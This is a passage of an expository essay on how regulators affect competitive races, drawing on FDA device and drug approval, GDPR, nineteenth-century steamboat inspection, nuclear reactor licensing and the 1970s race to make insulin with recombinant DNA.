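The time a regulator takes to approve a product can affect the reward for being first. In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new high-risk medical device. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first company to enter a new class of devices with those that followed. The pioneers spent 34 percent longer in the approval process, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies waits of about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a device to market.

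Earlier studies of drugs found the opposite, that regulators approved the first entrant faster than later ones. In an online discussion of the research, Stern (2013) pointed out that the approval system therefore gives drug pioneers more time alone on the market and device pioneers less.

Suppose one device maker applies for approval a year before its rival, and each month alone on the market is worth $2 million. If both wait equally long for approval, the first applicant has the market to itself for 12 months, worth $24 million. If it waits 7.2 months longer than its rival, it has only 4.8 months, worth $9.6 million. A company that might come first or second would then have less reason to skip tests to come first.

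The delay weakens the race less than this comparison suggests. A company that is sure to be first still gains a month of sales for every month it saves before applying, just as it would without the delay. The delay can also make each company wait for another to apply first so that it can learn from that application. Patients would then wait longer for a useful device.

Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, but fell when the FDA published clear guidelines on how it would assess a type of device. Much of the pioneer's delay therefore seems to come from uncertainty about what evidence the regulator wants, rather than from close study of unfamiliar technology, which might have justified a long review. A more capable FDA that wrote its guidelines early would serve patients better, but it would also restore part of the reward for being first.

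The main weakness of Stern's study as evidence on racing is that it measures time spent in approval, which does not show whether companies rushed development or tested less carefully. First entrants may also differ from followers in ways other than order of entry.

A second study, *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023), compares types of established medical devices for which the FDA relaxed its approval requirements with types for which it did not. After the FDA relaxed its requirements, innovation increased in quantity and quality, especially among smaller and less experienced firms. More companies entered, and procedures using the devices became cheaper. Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths. But the FDA chose to relax the rules for devices it had known for years, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if it did the same for a new technology.

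### Fewer rivals after a privacy law

Regulation can also slow a race by driving competitors out of the market, because a developer with fewer rivals usually has more to lose by being reckless. The best-known recent evidence on whether regulation drives firms out comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the arrival of new ones. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they would otherwise have gained from apps.

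Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no comparison group and had overlooked Google's first large-scale removal of outdated and low-quality apps in its store's ten-year history. The number of apps started to fall in late March 2018, with a loss of 116,654 in a single day, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no similar collapse. It lost about 8 percent of its apps before the law and 10 percent over the following quarters.

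Given this objection, the one-third figure should not be treated as the law's effect. The objection does not rule out some effect, and the Oxford researchers agree that the law may have made some apps unviable. The two causes may also overlap, because Google's purge included apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

Evidence from websites is more convincing. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of these vendors by 15 percent for EU visitors, and sites that faced larger penalties made larger cuts. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the published version reports that concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent. Companies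 owned by Facebook and Google gained the most relative to others.

Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018 and lasted only among advertising vendors, the group that regulators scrutinized most. Perhaps websites cut back when they expected strict enforcement and relaxed when it did not come. If so, the law's text had only a brief effect, and regulators' attention made it last among advertising vendors. The study did not vary enforcement, so it cannot confirm this.

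*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose and most vendors lost market share. Websites serving audiences outside the EU also reduced their connections to vendors, although the law did not bind them, which complicates using them as an unaffected comparison group.

These effects do not mean that the law slowed a race. The vendors that lost business were mostly small, while the largest companies strengthened their position. The rivals that matter most in a race are those close enough to overtake the leader. Removing a hundred competitors that were far behind could leave two leaders just as close together and as hurried as before, and both would have more money to spend on competing and lobbying.

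Concentration also hurts customers, who have fewer products to choose from and may pay more. But the law had benefits too. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the app study found that European apps became less intrusive. The estimated loss to consumers does not include this improvement.

### Capacity, stringency and racing

Bennett and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues, and Duflo and colleagues all examine how people apply a roughly constant legal standard, so their findings mainly concern capacity. The studies of emissions limits, relaxed device rules and privacy law examine changes in stringency. Stern's study concerns both capacity and stringency, since the law requires approval but the speed of approval depends partly on how well the regulator has prepared.

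| Study | What differed | What the finding concerns | What it measures about racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Expected competition | Neither, since no regulator is involved | Haste and its effect on quality |
| Bennett and colleagues | Number of nearby rivals | Capacity, when the state delegates inspection | Competition for customers, with no prize for being first |
| Pierce and Snyder | Emissions limit | Stringency | Nothing |
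| Agarwal and colleagues | Which supervisor examined the bank | Capacity, including independence | Nothing |
| Duflo and colleagues | How auditors were assigned, paid and checked | Capacity | Nothing |
| Stern | Order of entry | Mostly capacity | The reward for being first, but not haste |
| Rogers | Approval requirements | Stringency | Number of entrants, but not haste |
| Janßen and colleagues, Johnson and colleagues and Batikas and colleagues | Privacy law | Mostly stringency | Number or size of rivals, but not haste |

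No study in the table measures whether a more capable regulator made competitors race less. Hill and Stein come closest to measuring a race, but no regulator oversees how carefully biologists determine protein structures. Duflo and colleagues have the best evidence that regulatory capacity changes conduct, but the Gujarat plants they studied were not competing for a prize. Together, the two results do not show that Gujarat's audits would have slowed the biologists. An inspection that gets a factory to pay for a filter might not get a developer to wait a month if it expects to lose its whole market by waiting.

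## Steamboats, medicines and nuclear power before and after regulation

Steamboat owners, drug companies and reactor manufacturers all had reason to hurry, and Congress changed the regulator in each industry. Comparing one industry before and after the change avoids many of the differences between industries, but the comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the same years.

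### Steamboats and the weak law of 1838

Steamboats on the Ohio and Mississippi competed on speed for passengers and freight. An engineer could make a boat go faster by raising the steam pressure in its boilers. A safety valve limited the pressure by releasing steam once it was strong enough to lift a weight. But as J. O. Campbell wrote in *The New Steamboat Law at the West*, an 1852 letter to Scientific American, crews that did not want to be beaten hung extra weight on the valve.

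Hurrying at ordinary stops may have killed more people than races between boats did. Crews kept up steam at the dock to leave quickly, but the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level could then fall far enough for the exposed metal to overheat and weaken. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that the great majority of explosions happened at or near docks, and they call racing a debatable cause.

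The first American steamboat explosion was in 1816. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and in July Congress passed its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. The act required a boiler inspection every six months. The owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector and paid the inspector $5. The act set no standard for a sound boiler and required no pressure test.

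*Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) describes the results of steamboat inspection, drawing on an 1848 report by Edmund Burke, the federal Commissioner of Patents. Steamboats passed through many judicial districts, so captains could choose the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for the fees. Mashaw calls this a regulatory race to the bottom. New York's emissions garages had a similar incentive about 150 years later.

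The penalties were severe but rarely enforced. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years of hard labor, and in a lawsuit an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Juries were unwilling to convict crews of manslaughter for carelessness alone. In ten years the government brought only 18 prosecutions and won nine convictions, and it later cancelled some or all of the penalty in six of them. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. Burke's informants thought the threat of liability had nevertheless driven some responsible owners out of the business, leaving it to less careful ones.

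### Salaried inspectors and licences

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress created a much more capable regulator for passenger steamers. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, who oversaw local inspectors on fixed salaries. Owners still paid fees, but the money went to the Treasury. Inspectors could arrive without notice. Working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors tested each boiler by filling it with water at up to one and a half times its permitted working pressure. They could also put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. Engineers and pilots needed licences, which inspectors could revoke. An inspector in one district could not undo a repair order issued in another.

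The pressure limit applied to all the competing boats and directly affected their speed. Campbell expected many of the fastest boats to become much slower. Larger engines could have made up for the lower pressure, but he thought they would be too heavy for the shallow western rivers.

Many owners supported licences for engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have protected careful owners from rivals who saved money by hiring unqualified engineers. They also suggest that owners may have wanted to shift more of the cost of training and selection to the government and the engineers.

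Enforcement was uneven at first. In July 1853, six months after the law took effect, Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* reported that boats around New York did not seem to be strictly following the rules on lifeboats and life preservers. The supervising inspectors complained that pay in some ports was too low to keep competent people. But inspectors did use their powers. In one early case, Cincinnati's inspectors suspended pilots who had collided in fog after failing to sound their bells and whistles often enough. By 1855 some owners of exempt boats were asking for inspections, and insurers had become more willing to cover boats that had passed inspection.

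### Did the 1852 law save lives?

The Treasury counted 1,571 deaths in the five years before the law and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it, which suggested that the law was a huge success. Mashaw warns that the earlier count came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated the deaths. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If they exaggerated as much before the law, the true earlier figure would be about 800, and deaths would still have fallen by about 60 percent.

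Langlois and colleagues compiled better figures from ship registers and estimated how far passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers. The table shows averages of their yearly rates.

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 4.4 | 23.8 |
| 1833–1837, before the first law | 2.3 | 22.1 |
| 1839–1843, after the first law | 1.0 | 8.3 |
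| 1848–1852, before the second law | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| 1853–1857, after the second law | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 1858–1860 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, so the lower rates after each law in the table may not be due to the laws. Langlois and colleagues therefore estimated how far each law moved the rates away from this trend, allowing for the boats' age and how crowded they were. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. After the 1852 law, explosions were about 65 percent lower and deaths about 83 percent lower than the trend would imply. The researchers repeated the test as if the 1852 law had come in 1848 or 1850, and found no significant effect at either date.

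The law's benefit seems to have shrunk over time. Projecting the earlier trend forward, Langlois and colleagues estimated that explosions were 77 percent less frequent in 1853 than they would have been without the law, but only 42 percent less frequent in 1860. The law may therefore have hastened improvements that the industry would have made anyway. These estimates are rough because they rest on only eight years of data after the law.

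New technology is the main rival explanation. Shortly before 1852, many boats adopted a pump that could feed the boilers while the boat was docked, which removed a major cause of explosions. Practical glass water gauges appeared around 1850, and wrought iron replaced weaker cast iron in boiler ends. The effects of the technology and the law are hard to separate because the law required gauges and an adequate water supply, which sped up the adoption of gauges and pumps. Ownership also changed, with the share of boats that had five or more owners falling from 32 percent in 1840 to 14 percent in 1860. An owner with a larger stake had more reason to supervise the crew.

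John G. Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) presents steamboats as an unregulated industry that failed until public anger and scientific advice persuaded Congress to act. Langlois and colleagues object that safety was improving all along, and suggest that federal research may have helped more than federal rules. In the 1830s the Treasury paid for the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study exploding boilers. Its researchers found that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one, contrary to what many western steamboat men believed. Few people on the rivers read the results until 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from them.

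The timing makes the inspectors a more likely cause of the drop in explosions than the report. The rate stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 explosions per 100 million person-miles from 1849 to 1852, then dropped to 0.2 in 1853. It would be a coincidence if boat crews had absorbed the report just as the inspectors arrived, although a widely read report might take years to change practice.

Other dangers persisted where the inspectors had no legal authority. The U.S. Congress had exempted ferries and tugs from the 1852 law, and the law did not require sailing vessels to carry lights. The supervising inspectors asked for a lighting requirement in 1853 but still did not have one in 1860. That year, according to Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860*, collisions killed 308 of the 474 people who died in steamboat accidents. Most of those killed in collisions were aboard the *Lady Elgin*,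 which sank in Lake Michigan after colliding with a schooner.

The steamboat record is good evidence that a capable regulator reduced harm in a competitive industry. It is weaker evidence about racing, because the figures measure explosions and deaths, not how hard crews pushed their boats. Campbell predicted in his letter that boats would slow down, but he wrote it before the inspectors had begun work.

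### Medicines from labels to approval

In the early twentieth century a drug company could sell a new medicine without testing it or getting permission. Companies competed heavily through advertising, and many promised cures they could not deliver. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labels and made companies disclose ingredients such as alcohol, opium and cocaine. Officials could seize a mislabelled medicine and prosecute its maker, but companies still did not need tests or permission before selling a medicine. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban covered false statements about ingredients but not false promises of a cure. In 1912 Congress banned fraudulent promises of a cure, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

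In 1937 manufacturers were rushing to sell versions of sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs that could cure serious bacterial infections. The S. E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form, and its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell but not its safety. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

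The FDA sent out almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists and recovered most of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. It could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied it contained alcohol, though it had none. If the label had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to remove it.

A 1938 law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had 60 days to object and could extend that period to 180. If it did nothing, the company could start selling the drug.

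How well this law worked depended on the reviewer. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. As a student, Kelsey had worked on the research that identified the poison in Massengill's elixir. She considered Merrell's safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. Merrell contacted the FDA about 50 times to press for approval.

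In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States. The American figure was low in large part because of a capable reviewer, who was working under a fairly weak law. That law barely controlled drug trials, so Merrell had been able to give more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research.

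Congress tightened the law in October 1962. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug, whereas before they could sell it if the agency did not object. They also had to show through well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and the FDA gained authority over trials in people.

### What it took to be first

Before 1938, the first company to sell a new drug was usually the one that manufactured and distributed it fastest. Massengill, for example, got its product to market sooner by skipping toxicity tests. After 1962, the first company to sell a new drug was the first to complete trials that satisfied the FDA. A company that skipped a necessary study could lose its lead when the FDA asked for the missing evidence.

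Speed remained valuable because companies usually patent a drug before testing it in people, so each month of trials and review takes away a month of protected sales. This gives them reason to run trials quickly and to seek approval on the least evidence the FDA will accept. In 1984 Congress reduced this loss by restoring up to five years of the patent time spent on testing and review. The same law made it easier for cheaper copies to enter the market once the patent expired.

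Drug approval also affected which companies could compete. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that stricter regulation greatly reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug companies but had little effect on that of the largest ones, whose sales grew as competition weakened. Europe's privacy law later favored the largest companies in a similar way.

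### The drug lag

Requiring proof that drugs work keeps useless products off the market but also delays useful ones. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) argued that consumers lost more from the delayed and missing drugs than they gained from the protection. American companies introduced an average of about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. A model based on the earlier years predicted that introductions would stay near their old level, so Peltzman attributed the entire drop to the requirement. He estimated that consumers' net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their drug purchases.

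William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain, where drug reviews were less demanding. He found that many drugs reached British patients first, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". Officials have a reason to be slow, because a harmful drug produces identifiable victims and a scandal, while people who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it could have helped them.

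Critics questioned whether the 1962 law caused the whole decline. New drug introductions had been falling since 1959, and companies might already have found many of the easiest drugs to develop. The thalidomide disaster could also have made doctors, patients and companies more cautious even without a new law.

Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas addressed this problem in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. British companies had heard the same news about thalidomide and faced the same scientific difficulties, so much of the American decline probably had causes other than the 1962 law. The steeper American decline suggests that regulation also played a substantial part. But Britain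 was not entirely unregulated, since it set up its own drug safety committee in 1963.

A second reply is that counting new drugs ignores their quality. The 1962 law made the FDA review products it had cleared since 1938. By 1984 the agency had found that about 1,000 of roughly 3,400 products lacked adequate evidence that they worked. Companies selling such products had been competing for patients' money without helping patients, so a fall in the number of new products was partly a benefit.

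The lag could also protect patients. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, might save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. One unsafe drug does not show that delay was worthwhile overall, especially since safer drugs of the same type also reached Americans late.

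Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) shows that FDA reviewers were already asking for evidence of effectiveness in the 1950s, before the law explicitly required it. Peltzman's unregulated baseline therefore included some of the regulation he wanted to measure. This could make the law's measured effect too small, but it could also explain why new drug introductions started to fall before 1962. Most of the lag disappeared in later decades, after companies began paying fees that funded more reviewers, which suggests that part of it came from limited capacity and not from the standard of proof.

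### Reactors at fixed prices

After the Second World War, US law gave the government a monopoly on the material needed to make nuclear power. Congress amended the law in 1954 to encourage private companies, with mixed results, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting the new industry and licensing its reactors.

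General Electric and Westinghouse wanted to establish their designs before utilities committed to coal or another type of reactor. Early orders would bring experience, further orders and decades of fuel sales. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility announced that General Electric would build its Oyster Creek plant for a fixed price of less than $70 million. Westinghouse also offered fixed prices. The manufacturer had to pay any cost overruns, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on about a dozen such plants.

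The sales strategy nevertheless succeeded. Utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, before any of the large plants had started operating. *Light Water* (1978), by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, describes how buyers treated manufacturers' hopes about costs as if they were results. By the time real construction costs became known, utilities had committed to many more plants.

Reactors also grew rapidly, because a larger plant was supposed to produce cheaper electricity. In 1963 the largest operating American power reactors produced less than 300 megawatts. Oyster Creek was designed for more than 500, and in 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered two reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts each. Manufacturers were selling designs several times larger than anything they had run, so they could not learn from operating one size before selling the next.

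### A regulator that also promoted the industry

As reactors grew larger, safety came to depend much more on emergency pumps that would flood the reactor with water. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. Regulators had expected a small plant's thick containment building to hold in radioactive material even if the fuel melted, but in a large plant, molten fuel might break through the building.

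In 1966 the AEC's independent safety advisers considered writing a formal letter urging more work on this danger. J. Samuel Walker recounts in *Containing the Atom* (1992) that the commission persuaded them to hold back and appointed a task force instead. The AEC division that developed new reactors also controlled much of the safety research budget, and its leaders were more interested in a future type of reactor than in the ones utilities were buying. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped before it could cool the simulated fuel. The AEC's own experts disagreed publicly about how far the results applied to real plants.

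The AEC had legal power and many skilled scientists, but its duty to promote nuclear power compromised its independence. The race also strained its staff, who had to assess dozens of applications for plants larger than any they had seen in operation. In 1973 the commission limited new reactors to about 1,300 megawatts of electricity until the industry had more experience. Manufacturers were competing on size, so this gave them a common limit, but it came a decade after the rapid growth had begun.

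Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The AEC's promotion and research work went to a separate agency. The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules, so the split changed the regulator's independence more than its expertise or the strictness of its rules.

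The race ended at almost the same time. Utilities had ordered about 40 reactors in 1973. They later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and placed no new orders for three decades after that. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis but barely changed in 1974. High interest rates made plants much more expensive because they took a decade to build. Stricter safety requirements also raised costs, but many of them began under the AEC. The order figures are therefore weak evidence about whether an independent regulator slowed the race.

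### Policing by other operators

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's fuel melted. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year to share such lessons and inspect each other's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, grade each plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but it tells the heads of all member companies how the plants compare. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

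Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why companies accepted this. Three Mile Island had shown that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each operator had a strong interest in the others' safety. In Gan's terms, the hazard externality was so visible that the companies organized to reduce it themselves.

Rees argues that INPO's influence still depended on the NRC's ability to step in when peer pressure failed. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987, the NRC discovered operators asleep there and ordered the plant shut. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment, and the company's top executives left.

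American reactors' output rose from about 56 percent of the maximum possible in 1980 to 88 percent in 2000. Output is an imperfect measure of safety, but more reliable plants usually have fewer emergency shutdowns. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was not responsible for all of the improvement, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also tightened its rules after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, operators had gained experience and some poor plants had closed.

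Conditions also favored mutual policing. Most utilities were regional monopolies in the 1980s, so they could share information without helping a competitor win customers, and no operator could gain the whole market by skipping maintenance. Reactor manufacturers had faced much stronger pressure to hurry in the 1960s and had created no comparable institution.

Competition arrived later, when about half of American reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity in open markets. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse after these sales and improved on some measures. An idle reactor earns nothing, so the new owners had a reason to avoid the problems that cause shutdowns. This is encouraging evidence about ordinary competition under a capable regulator, but the owners were not racing to introduce a new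 technology.

### Learning, liability and falling demand

The timing of a law can make it look more effective than it was. Deaths from steamboat explosions fell by 78 percent between 1838 and 1839, from 47 to 10 per 100 million person-miles, yet Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the 1838 law. Congress had acted during an exceptionally deadly year, and the death rate would probably have fallen the next year anyway. Comparing several years before and after a law reduces this problem, but still overstates the law's effect if it followed a run of bad years.

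Industries also learn from accidents and experience. Langlois and colleagues had 27 years of figures from before 1852, so they could estimate how quickly steamboats were improving without effective inspection. Large nuclear plants had barely started operating when Congress divided the AEC, so there was no long trend to project. A foreign comparison can help, as the one with Britain did in the drug lag debate, but only if the data are comparable. In 1840 a committee of the U.S. Congress credited France's strict steamboat code with its relatively few accidents, but a country can also have few accidents because it has few boats.

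An industry learns partly from its regulator. Steamboat inspectors investigated accidents and tested safety devices, and INPO spread lessons between plants. Subtracting all learning from the measured improvement would therefore also subtract part of regulation's effect.

Changes in liability could bias the comparisons in either direction. The 1852 steamboat law stopped treating an explosion as evidence of negligence. Safety improved even though owners faced a weaker threat from lawsuits, which strengthens the case for crediting the inspectors. American courts made it easier to sue drug manufacturers during the 1960s, and more than 1,000 patients sued Merrell over another drug, MER/29, that caused cataracts. Fear of such lawsuits may account for some of the decline that Peltzman attributed to the FDA. Nuclear operators had less to fear from lawsuits because Congress had capped their liability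 for accidents in 1957.

Falling demand complicates the reactor case most. Steamboat traffic on the western rivers grew by more than a third between 1852 and 1857, so falling demand does not explain the drop in explosions. Reactor manufacturers, however, lost their customers just as their regulator became independent. A stronger AEC in 1966, when utilities were ordering reactors faster than anyone could test them, would have shown much more clearly whether regulation can slow a race.

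## Insulin, Covid-19 vaccines and driverless cars under different regulators

Competitors in the same race sometimes face different oversight. Comparing them avoids the main difficulty with the steamboat and reactor cases, where technology or demand changed at about the same time as the regulator. But competitors also differ in skill, aims and luck, and some choose where to work because of the rules.

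### A pause in genetic engineering

In 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford developed a practical way to splice genes from one organism into a bacterium. Scientists call the combined material recombinant DNA. At the time, people with diabetes injected insulin from pigs and cattle, so human insulin made by bacteria was likely to have a large market. But biologists feared that altered bacteria might resist antibiotics or spread cancer-causing genes.

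In July 1974 a committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and proposed safety rules under which the work could resume. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Robert Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, reports no known violation of the voluntary pause. Scientists kept to it without a regulator, though a commercial product still seemed distant at the time.

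The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, turned the Asilomar proposals into guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories ranged from P1, which needed little beyond normal practice, to P4, which needed airlocks and protective clothing. The NIH director had to certify each new plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries a gene into a bacterium, before researchers could use it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH relied on scientists' sense of professional duty and fear of losing NIH grants. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

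Sources disagree about how far the guidelines bound private companies. When NIH (1976) released them, it said they governed its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and that it expected others to adopt them. Cook-Deegan writes that privately funded researchers complied voluntarily, while the National Library of Medicine writes that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. Cook-Deegan's account fits better with NIH's statement and with Congress's failure to pass any bill on the subject.

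### An uncertified plasmid in San Francisco

Three groups led the race for insulin. William Rutter and Howard Goodman ran a joint team at UCSF, and Walter Gilbert ran one at Harvard. The third was Genentech, which Boyer had founded in 1976 with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson.

The UCSF team first tried to put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. It wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory that was easier to work with and less likely to spread between bacteria. In mid-January 1977 NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322 but wanted more data before the director certified it. Boyer phoned San Francisco with the news, and Axel Ullrich, a researcher who had been in the country for six months, started work.

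Cook-Deegan concludes that Ullrich at first mistook approval for certification. Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on February 4 that NIH had not certified the plasmid, but he continued until March 2, when he confirmed that he had cloned the gene. Rutter then spoke to NIH's deputy director, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19. NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on April 18. The team repeated the experiment with pMB9 and announced success at a press conference on May 23, without mentioning the earlier attempt.

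The rule delayed the announcement by less than three months and made the work no safer. Tests later showed that pBR322 was the safer of the two plasmids, and NIH certified it in July. The advisory committee met only four times a year, while scientists close to cloning a gene worked around the clock. NIH's recombinant DNA office, which called itself "desperately understaffed", often announced its decisions by phone. More staff and faster reviews would have reduced both the delay and the temptation to break the rule.

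Nicholas Wade, a journalist at Science, made the breach public in September 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the team had finished so quickly under strict guidelines when a Harvard group was taking much longer. The Senate held hearings, but investigations by UCSF and NIH ended without further action.

NIH could penalize researchers by freezing their grants. It froze the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas, a Harvard Medical School biologist, for five months because a required agreement was missing from its files. Investigators eventually found that his laboratory had followed the safety rules. The delay was longer than the one NIH had imposed on a laboratory that used a forbidden plasmid.

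UCSF also did not lose its patent for breaking the guidelines. In 1995 a federal court ruled the patent unenforceable because it found that the researchers had knowingly used pBR322 to save time and had misreported the plasmid in their patent application. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 1997 because compliance with the guidelines had no bearing on whether the invention deserved a patent, though it found the disputed claims invalid on other grounds. In the two-firm game, by contrast, a regulator deters cheating by taking away the prize.

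### A military laboratory and a rented warehouse

The teams competing to produce human insulin worked under very different rules. Scott Stern (1995) explains in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* that the university teams copied natural genes from tissue. For human genes this required a P4 laboratory, and almost all of those in the United States were military facilities for biological warfare research.

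Gilbert's team secured a month at Porton Down, a military research center in England. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry It Sort of Leaked* (1978) attributed the trip to less stringent British regulations, but the team still faced strict precautions there. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert describes a laboratory that staff could sterilize completely if an alarm went off. Ullrich went to a facility in France owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, where containment rules were slightly looser.

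Both trips failed because of contamination. Gilbert recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert* that his team planned to use a piece of the rat gene as a tag to find the human gene. But dried rat DNA on a glass tube or gel plate had contaminated the human material before the trip, so the team isolated the rat gene again. They found out too late in their month to start over. Ullrich's material became contaminated while he was travelling.

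Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals instead. Its partners at the City of Hope medical center, Keiichi Itakura and Arthur Riggs, had cut the time needed to make a gene from years to weeks. According to Scott Stern, NIH's guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so the company needed only minimal precautions and could work in a leased warehouse. On August 24, 1978, its team made human insulin with bacteria.

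| Team and goal | Source of the gene | Main constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF, rat insulin | Rat tissue | Certified plasmid, secure laboratory | Broke the rule, repeated the work and still announced first |
| Harvard, rat insulin | Rat tumor | Federal and city rules | Bacteria made rat insulin by mid-1978 |
| Harvard, human insulin | Human tumor | P4 laboratory | One month in England, contaminated material |
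| UCSF and Eli Lilly, human insulin | Natural human material | High-containment laboratory abroad | Trip to France, contaminated material |
| Genentech, human insulin | Chemicals | Minimal precautions | Succeeded in August 1978 |

The case for treating synthetic DNA differently was reasonable, because a synthetic gene contains only the sequence that chemists choose, whereas material from human tissue might include unknown viruses. But bacteria that made an active human hormone could still be dangerous. Genentech's scientists reduced that danger by having the bacteria make the hormone attached to a bacterial protein, which kept it inactive until chemists cut it free.

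The comparison is only partly fair, because the teams had different goals. Scott Stern points out that copying natural genes could teach university scientists how genes work, while a synthetic gene was mainly useful for making the product. Genentech would probably have chosen synthesis whatever the rules. Stern thinks Gilbert's team might have finished about the same time as Genentech if its material had been clean, but Ullrich would have finished later even if the French trip had gone well.

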